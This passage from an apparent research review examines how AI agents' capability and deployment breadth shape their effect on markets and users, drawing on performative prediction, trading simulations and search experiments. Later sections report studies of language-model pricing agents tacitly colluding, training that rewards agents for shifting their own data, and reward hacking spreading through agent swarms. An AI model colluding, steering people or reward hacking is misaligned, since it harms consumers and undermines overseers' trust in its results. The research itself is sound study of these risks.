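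Customers may also stay with a product out of habit. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with users of Google's search engine. Making people choose a search engine barely increased the share of Bing, Microsoft's rival. But many of those whom the researchers paid to try Bing preferred to keep using it, and many whose default they switched to Bing never switched back. The researchers estimate that Bing's share would double without inattention, mistaken beliefs about quality and the effort of switching. Google would still be far ahead, since it handles the great majority of searches. Quality may explain much of that remaining lead. In their summary for ProMarket, the researchers say that Google is better, but that users overestimate by how much.

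The market for AI models shows a similar gap between share and measured skill. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied usage on Microsoft's Azure cloud service and on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. They found that open-source models cost about 90 per cent less than closed models of the same measured intelligence, yet consistently handled less than 30 per cent of the tokens, the pieces of text that models process. This could reflect lock-in, but closed models may also be more reliable or better suited to particular jobs in ways that the intelligence scores miss. Demirer and colleagues also found frequent turnover among the leading models, which suggests that any lock-in is fairly weak.

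A large market share may also bring less power than Cournot's formula implies. Syverson describes another standard model, in which each firm sells its own variety of a product. When customers become more willing to switch between varieties, the cheapest firms gain market share while profit margins shrink, so concentration rises as power over prices falls. Market share also depends on how broadly one defines the market. A trading program might handle 0.01 per cent of all share dealing but 30 per cent of the dealing in one small company, and only the second figure would indicate its effect on that company's share price.

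### Where the analogy fails

Cournot's producers can only choose how much to sell, but an AI agent may act outside any market. A program that controls a dam's floodgates, for example, sells nothing, so neither sales nor prices can measure its effect. Its reach depends on what its commands do, which is closer to integration than to market share.

Within a market, too, the model leaves out the possibility that other traders copy a program that is usually right, which would increase the effect of each of its orders. Cournot assumed that the goods were identical, so in his model a crate of water lowers the price by the same amount whoever bottled it. Because this result follows from the assumption, it is not evidence against an effect from copying.

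The model also leaves out new actions that a capable agent may find. In the example, the newcomer obeys its licence, but a real firm might lobby to have the limit lifted, buy its rival, or sell through a second company with its own licence. Succeeding at any of these takes skill, though of a different kind from bottling water cheaply. If a newcomer with a cost of 10 escaped its one-crate limit, its effect on the price would grow from 0.5 to 20 euros, while with a cost of 40 it would grow only to 10. Low cost, which was irrelevant under the limit, would then account for half of the 20-euro effect.

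Finally, software is much easier to copy than a factory. Peltzman's three clever car makers would have to raise money and build plants before they could threaten General Motors. A developer can run another copy of an AI agent as soon as computing power is available, and doing so has become much cheaper. A later version of *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, 2026) reports that the price of a given level of intelligence has fallen roughly a thousandfold. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that new models on OpenRouter gained users rapidly and that their usage levelled off within weeks. An agent may therefore be a price-taker at its release and a price-setter a month later without becoming more capable.

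## Evidence from machine learning theory: systems that shift their own data

The producers in Cournot's model move a price by selling more or less, but a prediction can change an outcome more directly. A bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) gave this example in the paper that introduced *performative prediction*, the study of models whose release changes the data they predict.

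### Retraining on data that the model has changed

Machine learning usually treats data as draws from a fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed distribution with a *distribution map*, D(θ), which gives the distribution of the data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. D(θ) plays the same role for predictive models as P_π does for agents.

They illustrate the map with a biased coin, but the same formula fits loans. Suppose a bank lends to new restaurants, half of them risky and half safe. If the bank's model forecast a 50 per cent chance of default for everyone, 70 per cent of the risky restaurants and 30 per cent of the safe ones would default. For every 10 percentage points the model adds to its forecast for the risky restaurants, the bank charges them a higher interest rate, and their default rate rises by 2 points. For every 10 points the model takes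 off its forecast for the safe restaurants, the bank charges them a lower rate, and their default rate falls by 2 points.

A model trained on the old records forecasts that 70 per cent of the risky half will default, and the resulting interest rates push defaults up to 74 per cent. The bank retrains on the new records, forecasts 74 per cent, and sees 74.8 per cent default. With further retraining, the forecasts approach 75 per cent, where forecast and outcome agree. A model at this point is *performatively stable*, meaning that it is the best model for the data it produces, so retraining does not change it.

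A bank that knew how borrowers respond to its forecasts could reduce its average error further by exaggerating the risk. If it forecast an 83.3 per cent chance of default, 76.7 per cent of the risky restaurants would default. The forecast would be almost seven points too high, but the average squared error would fall from 0.1875 to 0.1833 because outcomes nearer to certainty are easier to predict. This model is *performatively optimal*. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the first way of reducing error *learning* and the second *steering*, since in the second the bank pushes its borrowers towards more predictable behaviour.

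Whether retraining converges depends on the *sensitivity* ε of the distribution map. If the parameters of two models differ by d, the data they produce differ by at most ε × d, where the difference between two sets of data is the average distance the points in one must move to turn it into the other. Two other numbers describe the loss function, which scores the model's errors. β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes as the data change, and γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, a measure of how sharply errors grow as the parameters move away from the best ones. The proof has four steps.

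1. Two models that differ by d produce data that differ by at most εd.
2. That difference in the data changes the slope of the loss by at most βεd.
3. Because the loss has a curvature of at least γ, the best models for the two sets of data differ by at most (εβ/γ) × d.
4. If ε is below γ/β, this factor is less than one, so each round of retraining brings the model closer to a single stable point.

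In the loan example β and γ are equal and ε is 0.2, so the distance from 75 per cent shrinks from 5 points to 1 and then to 0.2. When the condition fails, retraining may never settle. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' counterexamples, the outcome is 1 if the forecast is below a half and 0 otherwise, so retraining switches the forecast between 1 and 0 for ever.

None of the three numbers measures the model's skill. Sensitivity depends on how strongly each person responds and on what share of the people in the data the model affects. If the model sets interest rates for only a twentieth of the borrowers in the data, the sensitivity is a twentieth of what it would be if the model set them for everyone. This share may differ from the lender's share of the market. A small bank that trains only on its own borrowers sets all of their interest rates, so it sees the full rise from 70 to 75 per cent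 even if it makes only one in a thousand of the country's loans.

### The most that one firm can change

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, asked how far a given firm could shift a population if it chose to. Their definition is

P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) × Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here U is the population, z(u) is the data describing person u now, and z_f(u) is what their data would be if the firm took action f. The function dist measures how far apart the two are, E averages over chance, and the sum runs over everyone in U. The supremum, "sup", is the largest average change that any action in the set F could cause. For a video platform, U might be the people who post videos, z(u) the length of their videos, and f a new rule for ranking them. If the rule with the largest effect would change lengths by three minutes on average, the platform's performative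 power over length is three minutes.

Performative power is defined as a supremum, so it measures what a firm could do. A platform that never changes its ranking rule can have as much power as one that changes it daily. Investigators can get a lower bound by measuring the effect of any single action, without having to define the market or know the firm's aims. But like Turner and colleagues' formula for power, the definition assumes the best possible choice from the available set. It therefore leaves out the skill needed to find the most disruptive action, and cannot by itself show whether skill matters. Performative power also compares the present with what would follow a change of algorithm, while a footprint compares the present with a world in which nobody had deployed the system.

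Hardt and colleagues use the definition to put an upper bound on what a firm loses by ignoring its own influence. Let L be the most the loss can change when the data move by one unit.

1. Any available model moves the data by at most P from where they are now, so the data produced by any two models are at most 2P apart.
2. A model trained on data from an earlier deployment can therefore do worse on the data it produces than it did in training, by up to 2LP.
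3. The old data can also make the performatively optimal model look worse than it would prove to be, again by up to 2LP.
4. The trained model's loss therefore exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most 4LP.

With L = 1 and a monopolist's power of 0.4, the bound is 1.6, which is no limit if losses can only run from 0 to 1. As the bound approaches zero, the firm has almost nothing to gain from steering, so it loses little by learning from the data as it finds them. Hardt and colleagues compare such a firm to a price-taker.

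An engineer may care more about the gap between a new model's performance on today's data and its performance after release. Step 1 gives a tighter limit on this gap. Because the new model moves today's data by at most P, the gap is at most LP, or 0.4 for the monopolist.

### Many small firms

Hardt and colleagues model competition as a *mixture economy*, in which C firms have the same loss function and each person picks one of them at random. When one firm changes its model, the change reaches any given person with probability 1/C, so each firm has at most 1/C of a monopolist's power. With 20 firms, a monopolist's power of 0.4 becomes at most 0.02 for each firm, and the extra loss from ignoring one's own influence falls from at most 1.6 to at most 0.08.

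In the mixture economy, a firm's power shrinks in proportion to its share. In Cournot's market, a newcomer's effect on the price shrank faster than its share because the other firms cut their output in response, which firms in the mixture economy don't do. The mixture economy is also a poor test of the capability claim. All the firms want the same thing and people choose among them at random, so a better model could not win a larger share.

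Small firms can still change the data together. Suppose restaurants choose their bank at random, and each bank evaluates its model on records from the whole market. The table shows the point at which no bank would gain by changing its forecast if the others kept theirs.

| Number of banks | Forecast for risky restaurants | Share that default |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.3% | 76.7% |
| 2 | 78.6% | 75.7% |
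| 20 | 75.3% | 75.1% |
| Very many | 75.0% | 75.0% |

The exaggeration disappears as the number of banks grows, because no single bank can steer the market. But the default rate stays about five points above the original 70 per cent. Hardt and colleagues prove more generally that as the number of firms rises, the equilibrium approaches a stable point of the monopolist's distribution map. Each bank is right to treat the current data as fixed, but an engineer who tested a model on records from before any bank used a model would get the default rate wrong.

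### What market share leaves out

In the mixture economy, two firms would each have up to half of a monopolist's power. In another of Hardt and colleagues' models, two firms that each have half the market have no power. Both firms accept people whose score is above some bar, people can raise their scores at a cost, and everyone goes to the firm with the lower bar. Competition lowers the bar until the firms just break even. If one firm then raised its bar, all its customers would go to the rival and behave as before. A firm that lowered its bar would win everyone and change how they behave, but it would accept too many bad customers and lose money.

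Each firm's power is exactly zero because Hardt and colleagues count only actions that do not lose the firm money. A firm whose investors were willing to cover losses for a year would have some power. Many customers have already paid to reach the bar, and if one firm closed, they would face the same bar at the other. The two firms therefore have a combined footprint, even though each firm's own footprint is zero.

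A monopolist's power has a limit too, and this one gives the capability claim some support. People will go to some trouble to satisfy an algorithm, but only up to the amount they gain by using the service instead of the next best alternative. Write u for what acceptance by the service is worth to them, v for the value of the alternative, and K for the furthest that their data can move per euro of trouble. When u is above v,

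P ≤ 2K(u − v)

and when it isn't, the firm has no power. With K = 1, u = 10 euros and v = 8 euros, power is at most 4. If the firm improves its service until acceptance is worth 12 euros, the limit doubles to 8, although its market share was 100 per cent all along. If the alternative then improves by 2 euros as well, the limit returns to 4. What matters here is how much better the service is than its rivals, and a general advance in AI that improved every service equally would leave it unchanged.

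Under this result, skill could enlarge the response to each action, a possibility that Cournot's model excluded. However, u depends on more than skill. People who post on a video platform may value it mainly for its large audience. If so, part of the apparent effect of quality is an effect of reach.

Firms gain more power if they can treat each person differently. Suppose ten people post videos of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 minutes, and each is willing to add up to 2 minutes to satisfy the platform. A rule that promotes videos above a single minimum length gets at most two people to lengthen theirs, one by 1 minute and the other by 2, an average of 0.3 minutes across all ten. A platform that set a separate target for each person could get 2 extra minutes from each of them. Hardt and colleagues prove that full personalisation always gives a firm the most power that people's willingness to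 adapt allows.

Permission to personalise is part of the platform's action space, so this supports the deployment claim. In practice, the platform also needs the skill to predict what each person would tolerate, but under the definition it has the extra power as soon as the actions are available.

Hardt and colleagues also doubt that market share is a good guide to power on digital platforms, where accounts are easy to open and usually free, and a dormant account counts as much as an active one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner estimate a search engine's power over a website by multiplying the engine's effect on each visitor by the share of visitors who arrive through it. This is close to the claim that capability and breadth of deployment multiply, provided that greater capability raises the effect on each visitor.

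An average over a population can also miss a rare event. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, gives the example of a firm whose model finds a flaw in a market's rules. The firm exploits the flaw only once, so retraining has no continuing feedback to follow, but the rules change permanently as a result. A skilled enough firm could cause this with hardly any market share, though the size of the reaction would presumably depend on how much money the flaw was worth.

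### When separate deployers act alike

If all the firms in the mixture economy collude, their powers add up to a monopolist's, because a change that would reach 1/C of the population if one firm made it reaches everyone when all the firms make it. Twenty firms that each have a power of 0.02 have a joint power of 0.4, and the bound on how much they lose by ignoring their influence rises from 0.08 back to 1.6. Hardt and colleagues mention common ownership as one reason why firms might act together.

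Firms that deploy the same AI model can act together without agreeing to do so. If 12 of the 20 banks license one model and the developer updates it, the treatment of 60 per cent of borrowers changes on the same day. The developer has a power of 0.24, while none of the 12 banks has more than 0.02.

Different models may also behave alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 language models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models on the first leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance. On the second, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when their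 makers and architectures differed.

If accuracy makes models more alike, greater capability can raise their combined share even when each deployer's own share stays the same. This effect of capability on footprint is easy to miss because testing any single agent would not reveal it.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the quarter of applicants it ranks highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm instead ranked them with a language model picked at random from a pool, about 20 per cent got no interview. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes how applying elsewhere protects applicants much less when the firms' errors are correlated.

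Some of this agreement may come from the questions. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that any claim that models agree "too much" needs a baseline for how often independent models would agree, and that researchers judge how hard a question is by how many models get it wrong. The same answers can therefore be stronger or weaker evidence of monoculture, depending on the baseline. Agreement on exam questions is also only indirect evidence about how agents act in a market.

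Research on trading agents is more directly relevant to this question, and the results are mixed. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports that leading language models' failures to correct the market were correlated, and that the correlation grew with capability. When the agents relied on the same misleading information, the market could become less stable than one of only uninformed traders.

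By contrast, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes an experiment in which Hansen and Lee gave language models a herding test first run on finance professionals. The models followed their own private information 61 to 97 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 51 per cent for the professionals. But models explicitly instructed to maximise profit began to follow the crowd when doing so was profitable. A survey of the field, *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), concludes that nobody has tested which behaviour dominates in live markets.

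The herding results are weaker evidence against a large combined share than they seem. Herding means imitating other traders, but copies of one model can act alike without watching each other because they interpret the same news in the same way.

### Agents that change their own kernel

An agent acts repeatedly, so a small error about each transition can add up over a long plan. Mandal and colleagues worked out when repeated retraining still settles down if both the kernel and the rewards depend on the policy. Their method subtracts a penalty from the agent's total reward if it concentrates on a few states and actions, and λ is the weight of this penalty. Retraining converges to a stable policy if

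λ > 12 × S^(3/2) × (2ε_r + 5Sε_p) / (1 − δ)⁴

Here S is the number of states, ε_r and ε_p measure how sensitive the rewards and the kernel are to the policy, and δ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards.

The condition is very demanding. For an agent with ten states, δ = 0.9, fixed rewards and a kernel sensitivity of only 0.001, the weight λ must exceed about 190,000, so the penalty would far outweigh any reward the agent could earn. With δ = 0.99, the required weight is 10,000 times larger. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, so real agents might settle with a much smaller penalty. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) extends the analysis to a class of environments with very many states, where the original condition is least useful.

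Based on these figures, capability seems to play a separate role. Planning further ahead is part of what people usually mean by a more capable agent, and it corresponds to a higher δ in this formula. A longer horizon doesn't change the kernel's sensitivity, but it makes convergence much harder to guarantee, so two agents with the same footprint can need very different safety margins.

Short tests can also miss effects that develop slowly. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) deals with environments that adjust over several rounds of deployment. If traders take weeks to notice a program's patterns, a trial that ends after a few days will underestimate the program's effect on the market.

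Retraining at best finds a stable policy, which may yield less reward than the optimal one. Mandal and colleagues illustrate this with two actions, *a* and *b*, where using *a* more often makes *b* more rewarding. With a sensitivity of 0.2, always choosing *b* is stable and yields a reward of 0.5 per round, but choosing *a* 25% of the time yields 0.525. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) presents the first efficient algorithm that reaches the optimal policy. The algorithm estimates how small changes to the policy would affect the reward, including through their effect on the environment, and adjusts the policy to increase the reward. The guarantee again requires a penalty that is large compared with the environment's response.

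An agent that learns in this way changes its environment because doing so helps it meet its objective. Its skill then affects which of the available changes it makes, so two agents with equal reach can have different effects. The gain from steering still depends on how much a policy can change the kernel. If no policy can change it, the best steering algorithm does no better than ordinary learning.

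For predictions, Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, proved that a wide class of learning algorithms reaches stability if the firm may choose at random among the models it has tried. The result requires no assumption about sensitivity, so it holds however abruptly people respond, but reaching stability can take a large number of deployments, according to *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026).

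Mandal showed that the result does not carry over fully to agents. Choosing randomly among policies always achieves *local* stability, which means that no small change to the policies would increase the agent's reward in the environments they create. *Global* stability, which means that no alternative policy would do better, may be unattainable. How closely an agent can approach it depends on ε_P, which limits how much the kernel can vary across the agent's possible policies. When the agent learns only from the sequences of events it experiences, no algorithm can guarantee a gap from global stability smaller than a constant times δε_P/(1 − δ). With δ = 0.9 and ε_P = 0.01, that expression equals 0.09.

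The range ε_P is an upper bound on how much the choice of policy can change the kernel, and the remaining instability is proportional to it. This bears directly on the deployment claim because an operator may lower the remaining instability by narrowing the set of permitted policies, while a better learning algorithm reaches that level sooner but cannot go below it.

### Inputs that no action can affect

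At the opposite extreme, some decision problems have a part of the environment that the agent cannot affect. *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs* (2022) defines these problems by splitting the state into a part that the agent's actions affect, such as its stock of goods, and *exogenous* inputs that arrive independently of those actions, such as customer demand.

*Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (Maran, Salaorni and Restelli, 2026) uses the example of a retail investor whose trades change how many shares and how much cash the investor holds, but don't affect the share price. The agent would see the same prices whatever it did, so it can learn how they behave without experimenting, which makes learning much faster. For standard algorithms, the main term in the bound on losses during learning grows with the square root of price states × levels of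 holdings × actions. Here it grows only with the square root of the number of price states. With 50 levels of holdings and three actions, this term is about 12 times smaller.

When part of an environment is exogenous, an agent does not affect that part, however capable it is. For example, a reservoir controller's skill can affect whether the valley floods, but not how much rain falls. *When Predictions Shape Reality* makes a similar point about earthquake aftershocks, which a perfect forecast influences no more than a bad one. The strongest form of the capability claim, that sufficient skill always changes the environment, is therefore false for these problems as long as the agent's actions stay the same.

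Unlike the weather, prices are exogenous only while the investor is small. Maran and colleagues acknowledge that their split appears to assume that trades don't affect the market. They cite earlier work showing that, under mild assumptions, one can account for an agent's effect on the price by subtracting its cost from the agent's reward, leaving the price process unchanged. That covers the price the investor pays for a large order, but it leaves out other traders who learn the program's trading patterns and other investors who run copies of it.

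## Evidence from experiments and simulations

Theory can show how an AI agent's capability and the breadth of its deployment might each add to its effect on its environment, but it takes as given how strongly other people respond. Experimenters can measure those responses. They can also vary capability and deployment separately, which rarely happens in business.

### The same trader with more to sell

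Dicks and Gebbie (2022), in *A simple learning agent interacting with an agent-based market model*, built an artificial share market and fitted it to data from the Johannesburg stock exchange. Its simulated traders all use fixed rules. Thirty are market makers that continually offer to buy and sell, and the others follow trends or trade towards an estimate of the share's value. Dicks and Gebbie then added one agent that learns over 1,000 practice sessions how to sell a large holding in pieces. They tested holdings of about 3, 6 and 12 per cent of the market's daily volume, using the same learning method for each.

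The larger holdings caused more frequent liquidity crashes, in which a sale uses up all the offers to buy and the price plunges. Most of the market's statistical properties, such as how often extreme price changes occur, stayed the same. The exception was the Hurst exponent, which measures whether price movements tend to continue or reverse. It fell, meaning reversals became more common. Only the agents with the smallest holdings left the exponent within its original range.

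The same experiment is also a rough test of skill, because Dicks and Gebbie measured these properties every 100 sessions while the agents were learning. The agents' profits improved for about 250 sessions, but the market barely changed, apart from a slight further fall in the Hurst exponent when the holdings were larger. One would expect this pattern if skill and reach multiply, but the trend is small and comes from only a few agents.

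Earlier researchers had trained similar agents on recorded prices, assuming that the agent's sales would not affect later prices. One such agent cut trading costs by 10.3 per cent compared with a standard strategy. None of Dicks and Gebbie's agents earned significantly more than their shares were worth at the opening price. Dicks and Gebbie suspect that the other traders' reactions explain the difference, but they did not test this by training the same agent on a recording of their own market. The two studies also measured performance differently, so comparing them reveals little about how much the earlier method overstated profits. The simulated traders respond to each sale but never learn the agent's habits, so their reaction counts as footprint only for an agent trained on recordings.

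The response to an order also depends on which traders see it. Cheridito and Weiss (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders*, placed single sell orders of 10, 20 or 60 lots in three simulated markets. About 100 lots normally traded in the 150 seconds they studied. On average over 10,000 simulations, larger orders moved the price further in every market.

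Cheridito and Weiss's most telling example is a 60-lot limit order, an offer to sell at a stated price that waits until a buyer accepts it. The order had a modest effect among traders who acted at random, and a much larger one after they added traders who watch the balance between offers to buy and offers to sell. These traders reacted to the large waiting offer by selling too, which drove the price down. The order was the same size in both markets and took no skill to place. The difference came from integration, meaning how directly other traders acted on the order.

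### Copied trades and shared routes

Copies of an agent can together make up a larger share of its environment while the agent itself stays the same. In *Stock price formation*, Lussange, Bourgeois-Gironde and colleagues (2019) simulated 500 traders who each learn to forecast prices and trade. They varied the share of traders who copied whichever trader was currently the richest from 0 to 80 per cent. Price volatility hardly changed until about half the traders were copying, and then rose strongly. Crashes, defined as falls of more than 20 per cent, became far more common as the share of copiers grew.

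The researchers repeated the exercise with traders who copied the poorest trader still in business, and crashes again became more common. Even a bad policy can therefore disturb a market if enough traders follow it.

Lussange and colleagues also varied how fast the traders learned. Faster learning left volatility about the same but greatly increased the number of crashes. This offers some support for the capability claim, though a high learning rate makes a trader react more strongly to recent results, which is different from trading well. When the researchers replaced more than half of the learning traders with traders who acted at random, crashes almost disappeared. Random traders are less skilled than learning ones, but they are also less likely to act alike, and either difference could explain the result.

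Traffic simulations show that a system's effect doesn't always change in one direction as more people use it. Cornacchia, Böhm and colleagues (2022), in *How Routing Strategies Impact Urban Emissions*, varied the fraction of vehicles that followed a navigation app. Carbon dioxide emissions were highest when all or none of the vehicles followed it, and lower when about half did and the others took somewhat random routes. The quality of the app's advice stayed the same throughout, but fast roads slow down when every driver is advised to take them.

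### Rearranged search results

In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) ran an experiment to measure a search engine's performative power, the largest average change it could cause by changing its algorithm. Eighty-five volunteers installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results and recorded 56,971 clicks over five months, almost all on Google.

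When the extension swapped the first two results, the original top result's share of clicks fell from 43 to 24 per cent. Moving it to third place lowered its share by 27 percentage points. Whichever result came first received the most clicks, although several signs suggested that Google's order matched people's needs best. A deliberately worse ranking could therefore still steer most of the clicks. Hardt and colleagues had earlier derived a smaller figure from an observational study of search advertising, in which the top slot drew about 21 per cent more clicks than the second.

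Mendler-Dünner and colleagues estimate a search engine's effect on a market by multiplying its effect on individual searches by the share of traffic those searches supply. Their example is a price-comparison website that receives 80 per cent of its referrals from Google, 70 per cent of them while it ranks first or second. Demoting a result and adding advertisements and shopping boxes above it can reduce the top result's clicks by 66 per cent, and they assume an average loss of about 53 per cent across the two positions. Google could then redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30 per cent, of the site's traffic. If an engine supplied only 8 per cent of the referrals, the same rearrangement would redirect about 3 per cent.

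Swapping the first two results seemed to have a larger effect on Bing than on Google, although the Bing data cover only about 600 searches. If so, Google has more power over websites because of its share of searches, not because it has a stronger effect on each searcher. But the experiment varied only the arrangement of results, so it did not test the role of share. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner account for share by multiplying it by the effect on each searcher, and they argue from this that power is large only when both factors are.

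The method also assumes that rearranging the results of one search does not affect how people behave in the next. That is reasonable for occasional swaps that nobody notices, but would be much less so if Google demoted good results for months, because users might learn to scroll further or change search engine, and website owners might redesign their pages. An earlier experiment on Bing, part of the European Commission's case against Google, ended after one week because users were sensitive to the worse results. The browser extension measured people's immediate response to an action, so it missed their slower adaptation to a policy, which is also part of a footprint.

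### Language models that set prices

In a pricing experiment, the researcher sets the number of firms and chooses what runs them, so a more capable model cannot gain a larger role. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had language models set prices for two competing firms over 300 rounds. In each round, both models chose a price, received the rival's price and their own sales, and wrote notes for the next round. They could not communicate, and they were instructed to pursue long-run profit, with no mention of cooperation.

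Ordinary competition in this market leads to a price of 1.47, while a monopolist owning both firms would charge 1.92. In 42 runs with GPT-4, prices consistently settled above the competitive level. Under one set of instructions, the firms' joint profits came close to a monopolist's. Under a second set, which included a reminder that a lower price usually increases sales, joint profits were only about 55 per cent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level.

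The agents kept prices high partly by reacting to each other. When one cut its price, the other tended to cut too, and this response faded over several rounds. When Fish and colleagues reset some runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the agent set substantially higher prices. A firm whose records came from a more competitive period would find that the same price cut now brings a different response, so the transition kernel it faces has changed.

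Skill at setting prices mattered. Before the main experiment, the researchers tested five models in a market with a single seller. GPT-4 found the most profitable price in all three of its runs, and the other four models never did. A model that cannot price well on its own may have little chance of keeping prices high against a rival. Fish and colleagues also cite research finding that human managers with higher cognitive skills favoured keeping prices up, while those with lower skills undercut their competitors more.

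But the results do not show that stronger models charge more, because the weaker models never took part in the two-firm experiment. In February 2026 the researchers repeated it with GPT-5.2, a far more capable model, under the instructions that had brought GPT-4 close to monopoly profits. GPT-5.2 still priced above the competitive level, at 1.79 on average, but its profits were about 43 per cent of the way to the monopoly level. This difference between the two models, about two years of AI progress apart, was about as large as the difference made by a few words in the instructions.

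In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) extended the experiment to four firms and tried to hold capability roughly constant by using the cheapest model from each of four developers, with reasoning set as low as the developer allowed. Lee tested 11 combinations of models, each in 20 runs of 200 rounds. The table shows the results when all four firms used the same model. The middle column gives the fraction of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits that the firms closed.

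| Developer's model | Share of the possible gain | Cost per million input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 79% | $1.00 |
| Gemini | 72% | $0.25 |
| DeepSeek | 24% | $0.30 |
| GPT | None | $0.05 |

The GPT firms gained nothing because their prices drifted above even the monopoly level, where too many buyers stay away. Lee concludes that the tendency to collude is a property of the model. However, the models are only loosely matched in capability. The Claude model costs 20 times as much per input token as the GPT model, so some of the difference in their results may reflect capability. Gemini and DeepSeek cost about the same, but Gemini's firms still achieved three times as much of the gain as DeepSeek's.

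This suggests that two agents with similar skill and the same share can affect their environment very differently because they are inclined to behave differently. Neither the capability claim nor the deployment claim accounts for such a difference. An engineer who replaced one model with another of equal ability would have reason to test again, even if the deployment were otherwise unchanged.

In the mixed markets, an agent could have a large effect on its environment without earning more than its rivals. Gemini's model opened at the highest price and raised prices across the market, but it earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek models, which priced a few cents below it. Two GPT firms out of four were enough to stop any market from settling on a steady price. The GPT model earned the least, so an evaluator who looked only at profits could have missed how much it disrupted the other firms.

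### A learning method that rewards changing the data

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) kept the task fixed and changed how the agent learned. In their simplest test, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. One gives more reward in the current round but makes the next round worse, while the other gives less now but improves the next round by a larger amount. The designers want the agent to consider only the current round, just as a news recommender should try to predict what its readers want today without trying to make them more predictable tomorrow.

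Agents trained only on their immediate reward generally behaved as intended. When population-based training was added, they often learned to give up immediate reward to improve the next round. In this common tuning method, several agents learn side by side, and copies of the best regularly replace the worst. An agent that improves its own future conditions scores better over the whole period, so its copies spread. In a simulated recommender system, the same method led to larger changes in who used the service and in users' interests.

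These results are some of the best experimental support for the idea that an agent's internal properties influence its effect on its environment. Two agents had the same task and the same available actions, but only one shifted its own data. The cause was a change in what the training rewarded, not an increase in skill, although a more capable agent might find a way to shift its data sooner.

The incentive also depended on how the researchers deployed the agents. Each agent in the recommender experiment served its own group of users for a long time, so it benefited from any change it caused in them. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike found that regularly moving the agents between groups greatly reduced the effect. An agent then had less to gain from changing its users, because another agent would take over those users.

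### Neighbours who cheat

An agent's environment includes other agents, so an agent that changes their behaviour affects its environment. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Sumer Vaid (2026) studied how cheating spreads among agents, using six leading models and about 20,000 agents in 17 experiments. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

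A single agent makes up only 0.4 per cent of such a network. If the neighbour's influence accounted for the whole gap of 42 percentage points, a cheater with two neighbours would convert fewer than one other agent on average, and cheating would tend to die out. With ten neighbours, it would convert about four, and each of those could convert others. An agent this small could therefore have a large effect if it had enough connections, without being any more skilled.

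The network figures probably overstate the influence of one neighbour, since two neighbouring agents may both have copied a third. The 94 per cent figure is stronger evidence of cause and effect, because those agents rarely cheated on their own. However, it may not fully apply outside the laboratory, since copies of similar models may imitate one another more readily than people do, and a company that penalised cheating might see less of it.

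### What the designer decides in advance

In most of the simulated markets, the designers wrote the rules for how the other traders respond. A large offer moves the price a long way if those traders watch the order book, and less if they don't. Such a simulation can therefore show what follows from a given kind of response, but not how strongly real traders respond.

The simulations also leave out much of what makes footprints hard to predict. Dicks and Gebbie's sessions last 25 simulated seconds, and Cheridito and Weiss follow the price for two and a half minutes, so no trader has time to study the agent's habits and change strategy. The simulations also don't include customers complaining or regulators stepping in. These reactions could make a real footprint larger or smaller than the simulated one.

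The language models in the pricing experiments could only set a price and write notes. Like the firms in Cournot's model, they had no way to gain new actions, so the experiments test capability only in the narrow sense.

The two-firm pricing experiment has been public since 2024, so newer models may have been trained on descriptions of it. Their behaviour in it could then partly reflect what they have learned about such experiments rather than how they would set prices for a shop.

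### Different shares in different towns

Field experiments avoid invented responses, but the usual design can miss an AI agent's effect on its environment. A standard randomised trial gives a product to some people and compares them with others who go without. If the product also changes conditions for those without it, as an AI agent does when it affects its environment, the comparison group no longer shows what would have happened in the product's absence.

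A *randomised saturation design* measures how much a treatment affects people who do not receive it. Researchers randomly assign each area a share of people to treat, such as 0, 25, 50 or 75 per cent, and then randomly choose who receives the treatment within each area. They then compare untreated people in heavily treated areas with people in areas where nobody received the treatment.

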